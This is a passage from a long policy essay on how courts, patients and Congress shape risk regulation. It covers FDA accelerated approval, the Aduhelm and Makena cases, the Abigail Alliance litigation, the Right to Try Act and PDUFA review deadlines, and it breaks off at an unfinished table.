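The justices were about as deferential to this refusal as they had been to the NRC's waste rule. The larger inequality is in who can sue. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that shops hoping to sell a rejected e-cigarette could also sue, because the tobacco law allows suits by "any person adversely affected". Texas had lost two days earlier because the statute in its case allowed suits only by a "party". If an agency expects a lawsuit whenever it refuses a product but seldom when it approves one, it has a reason to approve.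 The fear of approving another thalidomide pushes the other way, and nobody has shown which pressure is stronger.

### Do courts give the public control over risk?

The best democratic argument for judicial review is that a town that loses every vote on a reactor can still win in court if the agency has broken the law, and that the agency has to defend its decision in public. Calvert Cliffs supports this argument. But it depends on Congress having made a decision that a court can enforce. When a statute requires "adequate protection" and leaves the level of risk to the agency, a judge has no numerical limit from Congress to apply.

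Federal judges also serve for life, and their politics seem to affect their votes. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied appeals-court reviews of decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold 72% of the agencies' liberal decisions and 55% of their conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold 58% of the liberal decisions and 72% of the conservative ones. These gaps should be much smaller if judges were only checking the quality of an agency's reasoning.

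Most court challenges to agencies fail. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, covers more than 1,500 agency interpretations of statutes that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The agencies won about 71% of the time. They won 77% when the court applied *Chevron* and 39% when it decided the question for itself. The end of *Chevron* may lower agencies' win rate by less than that gap suggests, because judges may have been more willing to defer when an agency's interpretation was already strong.

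Challengers who win in court can still gain a lot. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in 1990 that challengers eventually got major changes in roughly 40% of the cases that courts sent back to an agency. These studies cover many kinds of agency decision, so the figures for licences alone may differ.

Court review requires somebody to pay for lawyers and experts. Wright thought it "unrealistic to assume" that every licensing case would attract an opponent with enough information, energy and money. He therefore told the AEC's boards to examine environmental harm even when nobody objected. Without such a duty, judges mostly see the risks that worry a state or a well-funded organization.

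Some scholars think the greater drawback of judicial review is delay. Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that fear of lawsuits makes agencies pile up studies and avoid writing rules. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the federal car-safety agency, after losing in court, largely turned from writing new standards to ordering recalls. But a 2010 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that federal agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly.

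The nuclear waste rule took more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983). The delay did not stop Vermont Yankee, the reactor that had started the dispute, from operating. It started up in 1972 and was still producing waste when the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1983.

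## Patients' demands for faster access to unproven drugs

People with fatal diseases have often wanted the FDA to hurry, whereas neighbours who object to a reactor usually want the agency licensing it to slow down or refuse. The patients ask for drugs that nobody has yet shown to work, and they accept the danger because they expect to die without them. An agency that refuses them cannot easily claim to act with their consent.

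AIDS activists in the 1980s wanted the FDA to change its rules for everyone with the disease. Later campaigners argued that each dying person has a right to take an experimental drug, whatever the FDA thinks of it.

### AIDS activists at the FDA

In 1988 Americans with HIV had one obvious drug to take, AZT, and many could not tolerate its toxicity, according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. The FDA had approved AZT the year before, after a trial in which 145 patients received the drug and 137 received a placebo. Researchers stopped the trial when 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on AZT. Both sides of the later argument over faster access could cite this trial, because it showed in under a year that AZT reduced deaths, and some patients in the control group died without the drug while it ran.

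On 11 October 1988, the protest group ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and its allies shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland for a day. *The Nation* puts the crowd at 1,000, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* gives about 1,500. Police arrested 176 people, according to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation. Some protesters lay on the ground holding foam tombstones. One tombstone read "I got the placebo", and another read "Dead. As a person of color, I was exempt from drug trials."

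ACT UP's organizers had prepared a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and approval procedures, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). The group wanted researchers to compare new drugs with existing or other experimental treatments instead of placebos. It also wanted trials to admit people of all backgrounds and insurers to pay for experimental drugs. ACT UP said it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", only to act more quickly. That understated the demand, because the group also wanted patients to have access to drugs after Phase 1, the first small safety trials.

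The activists had a good argument that strict rules could ruin a trial. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes participants who had chemists analyse their pills, shared drugs with each other or secretly took other treatments. When enough participants do this, even a rigorously designed trial gives unreliable results. The protesters who chanted "WE'RE THE EXPERTS, LET US IN!" were partly right, since they knew what patients would tolerate. By 1990 government researchers had given activists a place on the committees that planned AIDS trials. This is one of the better examples of affected people improving an agency's evidence as well as pressing their own interests.

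### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

The FDA had begun to loosen its rules before the protest. From 1987 a company could supply an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients outside its trials if they had no satisfactory alternative, a controlled trial was under way and the company was actively seeking approval. Ten days after the protest, the agency published procedures for approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after fewer stages of testing. Officials had been working on these procedures since the summer, at the request of Vice President George H. W. Bush's deregulation task force, so the activists were not solely responsible for them. In 1989 the government backed a "parallel track", which supplied experimental AIDS drugs, while trials continued, to patients who could not join them.

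Those schemes gave patients drugs before approval. In December 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on incomplete evidence of benefit. It works in four steps.

1. The company tests the drug against a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. A shrinking tumour is one example.
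2. The FDA decides whether the effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The drug must also offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
3. The company sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to check the predicted benefit.
4. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

The first surrogate for AIDS drugs was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Researchers can see a change in that number within weeks, but a difference in deaths may take years to appear.

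A surrogate can mislead badly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. In a trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of the 755 who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos. CD4 counts also proved less reliable than activists had hoped. In the Concorde trial, British and French researchers assigned half of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to take AZT at once, and the other half to take it only when they became ill. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of the early group were alive, compared with 94% of the others.

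The next surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood, worked much better. The FDA used accelerated approval for the first protease inhibitor in December 1995, and doctors combined such drugs with older ones. The American death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. Many people would have died if the agency had waited several years for proof of longer survival.

The FDA introduced accelerated approval by its own rule, under a 1962 statute that required substantial evidence of a drug's claimed effect. Congress wrote a version of the rule into law in 1997 and broadened it in 2012. Those votes give accelerated approval better democratic backing than the Fermi reactor's licensing procedure had, since Justice Brennan could point only to Congress's silence to support that procedure.

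### What became of the accelerated drugs

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), covers all 278 applications to which the FDA's drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of these had a trial past its original deadline. Four were between five and almost twelve years late. The 35 late applications are a third of the unfinished ones but only an eighth of the total. A quarter of all the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, so many trials were not due yet. When companies did finish, they took 48 months on average, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*.

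Regular approval can rest on a finished trial that measured a different surrogate, such as the time before a cancer grows, rather than whether patients live longer or feel better. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2019, Bishal Gyawali and colleagues examined 93 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted for cancer drugs between 1992 and May 2017. The FDA considered the benefit confirmed for 51, but only 19 had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. For another 19, the confirmatory trial measured the same surrogate that had supported the accelerated approval.

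In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu and colleagues examined a later group of 46 cancer approvals, from 2013 to 2017, chosen so that each had at least five years of follow-up. They found trials showing longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46. Asianet Newsable's *Replimune’s First Commercial Drug Arrives* repeats the study's figure that 63% had gained regular approval, a much more favorable measure.

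| Approvals followed | Trials finished or benefit accepted by the FDA | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Shown to improve patients' lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 1992–2021 (HHS OIG) | 139 of 278 (50%), trials finished | 35 (13%) | 104 (37%) | Not counted |
| Cancer, 1992–2017 (Gyawali) | 51 of 93 (55%) | 5 (5%) | 37 (40%) | 19 (20%), survival only |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 (Liu) | 29 of 46 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) | 20 (43%), survival or quality of life |

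The last column probably understates how many of the drugs help. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides a difference in survival, and some trials were still running. But patients took Liu's 46 drugs on the promise of later proof, and after five years fewer than half of the drugs had it.

Withdrawals are also ambiguous evidence of how well accelerated approval works. The FDA accepts that some drugs it approves this way will turn out not to work, so a lack of withdrawals would suggest that the agency was too cautious or was failing to remove ineffective drugs. A more important measure is how long ineffective drugs stay on sale.

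### Aduhelm and Makena

Biogen's Aduhelm was an antibody that cleared amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two identical trials and stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. Later data showed that patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, by 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven who voted said no, and one was uncertain.

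In June 2021 the FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval, a route it had not put to those advisers. It accepted the removal of plaque as a surrogate for clinical benefit and gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. Three advisers resigned. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* recounts that some FDA staff shared the advisers' doubts and that two congressional committees later criticized the agency. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited its coverage to patients in trials. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before completing the confirmatory trial.

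Plaque may have had some value as a surrogate. A similar antibody, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people and won regular approval in 2023. That doesn't justify the Aduhelm decision, because the FDA asked its advisers one question, received a clear answer, and then approved the drug based on a different one. Public advice is supposed to let outsiders see why an agency disagrees with its experts, but here outsiders saw the experts answer a question that the approval no longer depended on.

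Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how hard it can be to withdraw a drug after approval. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2011, after a trial of 463 women in which 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on the placebo. By 2019, the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women had found no benefit. In that trial, 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo, and the babies in the two groups fared about equally well.

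FDA advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal that October. The agency's drug centre proposed it a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to one against the drug, and the FDA withdrew it in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed. The manufacturer argued that most women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and faced a lower risk than many American patients, especially Black women. That was a fair reason to run another trial but a weak one for continuing to sell the drug, because by then the only trial in its favour was the smaller one.

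Doubt about a drug counts against the company before approval but in its favour after accelerated approval, because the drug then stays on sale until the FDA has made the case for withdrawing it. The company also has little reason to finish a trial quickly when success would bring few extra sales and failure would end sales altogether.

### The 2022 reforms and the position in 2026

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to make companies start confirmatory trials before approval. The same law requires progress reports every six months, according to RAPS, and created a faster withdrawal procedure. The FDA first used that procedure against Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma. According to AJMC (2025), the agency had issued a safety alert about the drug in July 2021, only months after granting it accelerated approval, because patients taking it in the confirmatory trial seemed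 to die sooner. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024. These steps took seven months, far less than the thirty they took for Makena.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) returned to the subject in January 2025 with a review of 24 drugs given accelerated approval. It had concerns about three: Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its reviewers, its advisers or both. OIG wanted clear rules on when the agency's internal council on accelerated approval must advise. The FDA agreed only to keep better records of its meetings with companies, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

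Critics still disagree about whether the FDA's accelerated approval pathway is too strict or too lenient. Sarah Emond heads the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. In Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026), she says some people think tougher standards now keep drugs out of the pathway, while others think too many get through on weak evidence. Her institute wants an advisory committee to review every drug in the pathway and wants prices to change as evidence arrives. The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, replies that the pathway is "largely working as intended". Letting a drug's price rise only after its benefit is proven would address the incentive problem more directly than another reporting duty, because the company would gain from finishing its trial.

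Replimune's melanoma treatment Tudriqev, which the FDA granted accelerated approval in August 2026, is a fair test of the new arrangements. The agency had rejected it twice before its advisers voted ten to three in its favour. Tumours shrank in 24.2% of 91 patients, typically for more than a year. The confirmatory trial is under way, in line with the 2022 law, but it will not produce complete survival results until 2030. According to Asianet Newsable, the money Replimune had in March would last only into early 2027, so getting those results depends on the company selling the drug or finding new investors.

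Meanwhile, the FDA has relaxed its ordinary standard. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency made one well-controlled trial the default instead of two, along with supporting evidence such as animal studies. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 drugs, requiring one trial instead of two increased the number of useless drugs approved from about one to 22, not counting any protection from the supporting evidence. Many cancer drugs are also approved outside the accelerated pathway. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a *JAMA* study of two decades of adult cancer approvals, most of which were regular approvals of existing drugs for new uses on the basis of surrogates. Those approvals do not include the accelerated pathway's requirement to confirm the benefit, so stricter rules for that pathway would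 not apply to them.

### A constitutional right to take the risk

Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, in her early twenties, after trying to get experimental drugs, according to ReligionLink's *Is access to unproven experimental drugs a right to life issue*. Her father, Frank, led the Abigail Alliance, which in 2003 asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase 1. The FDA answered that this would give "almost total weight to the goal of early availability". The Alliance then sued, claiming a right under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving anyone of life or liberty without due process of law.

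In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the Alliance by two votes to one. Judge Judith Rogers argued that for most of American history the government had not blocked access to new drugs, and that it had begun to judge their effectiveness only recently. She also relied on *Cruzan*, a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that a patient may refuse life-sustaining treatment. She reasoned that people who may make a choice that ends their lives may also make one that could prolong them. Her ruling sent the case back to a lower court without giving anyone a drug. There, the FDA would have had to show that its policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

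In August 2007, the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented from the panel's decision the year before, wrote the majority opinion. He traced drug regulation back to a 1736 Virginia law against dispensing more drugs than necessary, and found a long tradition of keeping unsafe drugs from the public. Governments had seldom tested effectiveness before 1962, partly because the modern controlled trial did not exist until the twentieth century. Griffith also argued that the lack of earlier regulation proved little, since the same reasoning would give motorists a right to ignore speed limits.

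The Alliance compared its members to people who break a law out of necessity or fight off an attacker. Griffith replied that necessity cannot override a choice Congress has made, and that nobody can call an untested drug necessary or a reasonable defence. He cited a finding that only 5% of cancer drugs that enter human trials win approval. He wrote that *Cruzan* grew out of an old rule against forcing treatment on people, which does not establish a right to obtain it. He also asked how a constitutional right could depend on something as changeable as the FDA's definition of Phase 1.

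Rogers accused the majority of confusing whether a right exists with whether the government has good enough reasons to limit it. A right to try to save one's own life could exist even if the FDA often had good reasons to limit it. The Washington Times (2008) quotes her warning that denying a patient her only chance without a strict showing of need "presupposes a dangerous brand of paternalism".

Griffith made the stronger historical argument, and his distinction between refusing treatment and demanding it is sound. But as Rogers recognized, once the court denied that the right was fundamental, the FDA needed only a rational reason for its policy, and protecting patients from unknown drugs easily met that test. The agency never had to justify applying the same kind of caution to dying patients as to healthy ones.

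Griffith wrote that the Alliance could take its case to "our Nation's democratic branches". In January 2008 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and Congress eventually acted.

### The Right to Try Act

The libertarian Goldwater Institute first promoted right-to-try laws in the states, beginning with Colorado in 2014. The Senate passed a federal version without opposition in 2017, the House passed it by 250 votes to 169 in May 2018, and President Trump signed it that month.

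1. A doctor certifies that the patient has a life-threatening disease, has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug's maker may not pay the doctor for this.
2. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial, have no approval for any use and still be in active development.
3. The patient gives written informed consent.
4. The company decides whether to supply the drug. It may refuse for any reason, and it may charge only its direct costs.
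5. The company reports each year on the doses supplied, the patients treated and any serious side effects it knows of. The FDA can use bad outcomes against the drug's application only if they are critical to judging its safety.

The Act also protects companies and doctors from most lawsuits. It leaves out two steps in expanded access, the FDA's older scheme, which grew out of the 1987 rule.

| | Expanded access | Right to try |
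|---|---|---|
| Patient | Serious or life-threatening disease, no satisfactory alternative | Life-threatening disease, no approved options left |
| Who must agree | Patient, doctor, company, FDA and a review board | Patient, doctor and company |
| Can the patient make the company supply the drug? | No | No |

The FDA was rarely the obstacle. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2017 that the FDA had allowed 99% of nearly 5,800 expanded-access requests between 2012 and 2015. It usually answered emergency requests within hours. In about one case in ten, FDA officials asked for changes, such as to the dose or safety checks. Patients who use right to try do not get that review.

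The 99% figure leaves out patients whose doctors never applied or whose drug company refused. The Abigail Alliance had complained that the early-access programmes were small and that companies had no reason to join because they could not make a profit. Right to try does not change this. A small company may have barely enough of a drug for its own trial and may fear that a death outside the trial will frighten investors. Griffith had asked in 2007 whether patients would have a right to force companies to provide drugs, and Congress did not give them one.

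When Trump signed the Right to Try Act, he predicted that it would save hundreds of thousands of lives. The FDA's yearly summaries of companies' reports have covered only a handful of drugs, while expanded access handled well over a thousand requests a year even before the Act. Reporting started late because the FDA did not finish its reporting rule until 2022, but no plausible undercount would bring use close to Trump's prediction. The Act has symbolic value for people who believe the decision should be theirs, but in practice it moved the final say from the FDA, which approved nearly all requests, to drug companies, which often refuse them.

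### Whom organized patients speak for

Patients disagree about faster access to unproven drugs, so a politician who says that patients want it is siding with only some of them. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, and the National Organization for Rare Disorders both supported the FDA against the Abigail Alliance. Dozens of patient groups later opposed the right-to-try bill because they feared that weaker rules would expose desperate people to useless drugs and make it harder to discover which drugs work.

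AIDS activists split over the same question. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA not to accelerate saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, until its maker had run a much larger trial. Its members had spent several years taking drugs on the evidence of CD4 counts and wanted to know what kept people alive. Other activists were furious, because people dying that year could not wait. With hindsight, those who wanted faster access were probably right about protease inhibitors, though the more cautious activists had been right about early AZT.

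A person with a year to live and a person who will develop the disease in ten years have different interests in a trial. In a hypothetical example, a trial needs 400 volunteers and recruits 20 a month, so it fills in 20 months. If patients can get the drug elsewhere, recruitment may fall to five a month, and the trial would then take 80 months to fill. If 3,000 people a year take the drug in the meantime, the five-year delay means another 15,000 take it before anyone knows whether it works. They gain from early access if the drug works, but if it is harmful, the delay has harmed many of them, most of whom were not yet ill when the campaign for access began.

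This danger is real but avoidable. In 1989 researchers worried that free distribution of ddI, the first drug on the parallel track, was drawing people away from its trials. The trials still recruited enough patients to show that ddI slowed the disease. Congress's 2022 reform also helps, because putting a drug on sale disrupts a trial less once the trial has enrolled its patients.

Money also affects which patients the FDA hears from. In a 2017 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient organizations and found that at least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. A group may sincerely want what its donor wants, and a poor group could not afford to attend FDA meetings without outside money. But a company is unlikely to pay for a campaign to keep its own drug off the market, so the FDA will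 tend to hear more from patients who want a drug approved than from patients who want proof that it works first.

The people who pay for the drugs are much less organized. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs that had accelerated approval and overdue confirmatory trials, according to HHS OIG. Biogen first priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Medicare raised its standard monthly premium by $21.60 for 2022, partly to build a reserve for that drug, and officials later calculated that the premium could have been almost $10 lower. Very few people took Aduhelm, but millions of retired people without Alzheimer's disease paid more each month because of it.

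The FDA now wants to hear from patients much earlier in drug development. Its Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which FDA (2026) announced on 14 October, would match the evidence the agency requires to what companies can gather from small groups of patients. In BioSpace's *FDA’s new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices*, Karim Mikhail, who runs the FDA centre for biological products, says that hearing patients at advisory meetings is "way too late" because the company has already designed and run its trials. He wants people with a disease to help decide which benefits matter and how much risk is acceptable. The agency is taking public comments until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

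That is a sensible division of work, and it resembles Kagan's distinction between scientific findings and value judgments. Patients know better than statisticians whether another year of walking is worth a risk of liver damage, but their wishes are not evidence that the drug will give them that year. Choosing which patients to consult is harder. About 30 million Americans have one or more of as many as 10,000 rare diseases, according to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*. FDA's *Lessons Learned from our Roundtable with Rare Disease Advocates* (2026) describes a June discussion in which agency leaders met 15 advocates. The agency could survey a random sample of patients with each disease, including those who belong to no organization, before it decides how much risk they will accept.

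### A patient's risk and a neighbour's

BioSpace quotes an anonymous commenter on the new framework who wrote that such patients "are entitled to weigh risks that a regulator might not choose for them". That argument is persuasive when the patient is a competent adult who understands the evidence and is the only person at risk. The FDA can still insist on honest information, but it needs a stronger reason than the patient's own safety to refuse access.

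The patients' argument cannot justify licensing a risky reactor. An AIDS patient who took an untested pill did not endanger the neighbours. Even if nine in ten of the Fermi reactor's neighbours had demanded a faster licence from the AEC, they could have accepted the danger only for themselves, not for the remaining tenth.

Many drugs fall between those cases because some of the harm falls on people who did not choose it. The women who took thalidomide suffered some side effects, but their children suffered most of the injuries. Doctors prescribed Makena largely to benefit babies, who could not consent. Aduhelm's medical risks, including swelling and bleeding in the brain, fell on patients whose disease made informed consent difficult, and taxpayers and other people paying insurance premiums would have paid much of its cost.

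A patient's willingness to take a risk should therefore count most when the patient bears nearly all of that risk. This supports a lower standard of proof for drugs that treat dying adults than for headache drugs, as Isakov and colleagues' calculations also suggested. The patient's willingness does not oblige insurers to pay full price for an unproven drug or excuse a company from finishing its trial, because other people bear the harm if the drug fails or the trial is left unfinished.

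## Drug user fees and the other ways Congress keeps control

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and other countries approved 70% of new medicines first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The 1962 drug law had given the agency 180 days, but the agency faced no penalty for missing that deadline. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, or PDUFA, which makes drug companies pay for the review of their own applications, rather than paying for more reviewers out of taxes.

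In return, the FDA promised to act on nine in ten applications by a target date. Reviewers at first had 12 months for a standard drug, which the 1997 renewal cut to ten. They have six months for a "priority" drug, which treats a condition that existing drugs treat badly or not at all. Congress must renew the FDA's power to collect fees about every five years, so if the agency kept missing its targets, it could lose the money that pays its reviewers.

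User fees now cover roughly 70% of the cost of drug review, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). In the 2025 financial year, a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Congress requires the FDA to return the fees if congressional funding for the agency falls below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation.

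Steven Grossman, a policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says a fee buys a timely review but "does not buy yes". He is right that a company pays whether or not its drug is approved. The more serious worry is who sets the terms of the review.

### Who writes the bargain

Congress has renewed PDUFA six times, most recently in 2022. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that legislators treat each renewal as a bill they must pass, because the FDA depends on the money. Members therefore try to attach their own proposals, which Citeline's *Decorating The 'Christmas Tree'* compares to ornaments. Congress voted on accelerated approval as part of the 1997 and 2012 renewals. It used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on the market, three years after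 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

Congress must return to the drug user fee law every five years, whereas the Atomic Energy Act's "adequate protection" standard has no expiry date. Regular renewal is an advantage because it makes it harder for legislators to blame a law's faults on an earlier Congress, as they can with a standard set in the 1950s.

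But FDA officials and drug industry representatives write the first draft. They spend about a year negotiating a "commitment letter" that sets out the targets and what the agency will do with the fees. Patients, consumer groups and academics attend separate consultations, which FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act Stakeholder Consultation Meetings* (2025) invited them to join. The FDA then publishes the draft for comment, revises it and sends it to Congress. Legislators can change anything in it, but by then the agency and the industry, its main source of funds, have agreed on a package, and reopening it risks a lapse in reviewers' pay.

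The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published the draft letter for the next five years on 14 August 2026, held a public meeting in September and took comments until 16 October. It must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Democrats take over the Senate that month. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who set out his own plans for the FDA in February 2026, will no longer chair the health committee when it takes up the bill.

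The draft mostly concerns the industry's complaints about delay. It would give companies extra meetings about factory problems, which often hold up an approval even when the trials went well. After a factory inspection, the FDA could also extend a target date once while it considers the company's answers. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that the FDA has also proposed fee incentives, which only Congress can enact, for companies that run trials in the United States. These incentives would serve industrial policy and have little to do with whether a drug is safe. If a patient group had been in the main negotiations, it might well have asked for something else.

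### What happens just before a deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the targets made reviewers careless. They compared new drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They counted how many in each group later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons.

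The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers from Carpenter's team. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch" too. He published his data and a 151-page memo, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* also gives the figures for a longer period.

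| Version | Serious safety problem, approved just before deadline | Serious safety problem, approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |
| Extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The corrected percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of those 13 had belonged in the other group, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The two sides also disagreed about how to group the drugs. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but Carpenter's team put only 28% of them in that group.

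*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data, starting with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month target, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of the peak. Before 1992 there was no such peak in the sixth month, so the deadlines changed when officials made their decisions.

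For 337 drugs from the deadline era, they estimated the odds of later safety problems, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and those of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. They suspect that reviewers short of time neglect the last stage of the work, which is settling the label and the plan for managing risks.

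Three economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, also dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious other causes. With corrected data and additional variables, they found no robust or significant link. Nardinelli had also written the FDA's 2008 reply, so he was defending his own agency, but that doesn't make him wrong. A difficult drug may take reviewers right up to the deadline and also be more likely to cause harm later, even if nobody rushed the review.

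Some evidence of rushing comes from surges in approvals around dates that no legislature set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in those surges had more reports of hospitalisation and death, especially the drugs reviewers had hurried most. Haste probably does some harm, and PDUFA probably causes some of the haste, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a large effect would not show that the law was a mistake, because patients also gain when good drugs arrive many months sooner.

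Congress imposed the deadlines on behalf of patients and companies who wanted faster decisions. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the faster decisions also harmed some of those patients. Closer political control made the agency follow Congress's wishes but worsened the judgment Congress had created it to exercise.

### Patrols, alarms and stacked procedures

Members of Congress can't supervise thousands of licences. In a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that they don't need to. A legislature can look for wrongdoing on its own initiative through hearings, audits and inspections, which they called "police patrols". Or it can give outsiders the right to examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and go to court, which they called "fire alarms". McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators would prefer fire alarms, because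 patrols use up time on decisions that bother none of their supporters. The public hearings Congress required after the Fermi dispute are a fire alarm.

McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast went further in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), arguing that a winning coalition in Congress writes procedures that favour its supporters, so that the agency keeps reaching the coalition's preferred results after its members have moved on. For example, a drug company must prove that its product is safe and effective, whereas under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that an industrial chemical was dangerous. Few new drugs reached the market, and the EPA restricted hardly any chemicals. PDUFA also fits the theory well, since a deadline favours whoever gains from a quick decision.

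If this theory is right, the transmission belt works better than Stewart believed, because Congress can pair a vague standard such as "reasonably safe" with precise instructions about whom to hear and when to decide. But it transmits the wishes of the people who bargained over the procedure, who may not resemble the voters. Legislators usually seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts or donors. Fire alarms also help only people who know that something is wrong and can afford to complain. A patient who will suffer a rare side effect in ten years cannot know to object when the FDA sets its review targets. Terry Moe also objected in 1987 that scholars of "congressional dominance" often found agencies doing what committees wanted without showing that the committees had caused it.

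### Which tools reach a licence

Most of Congress's tools reach general rules or the officials who make them, and only a few can stop a particular product.

| Tool | Who has to act | Can it reach a single licence? |
|---|---|---|
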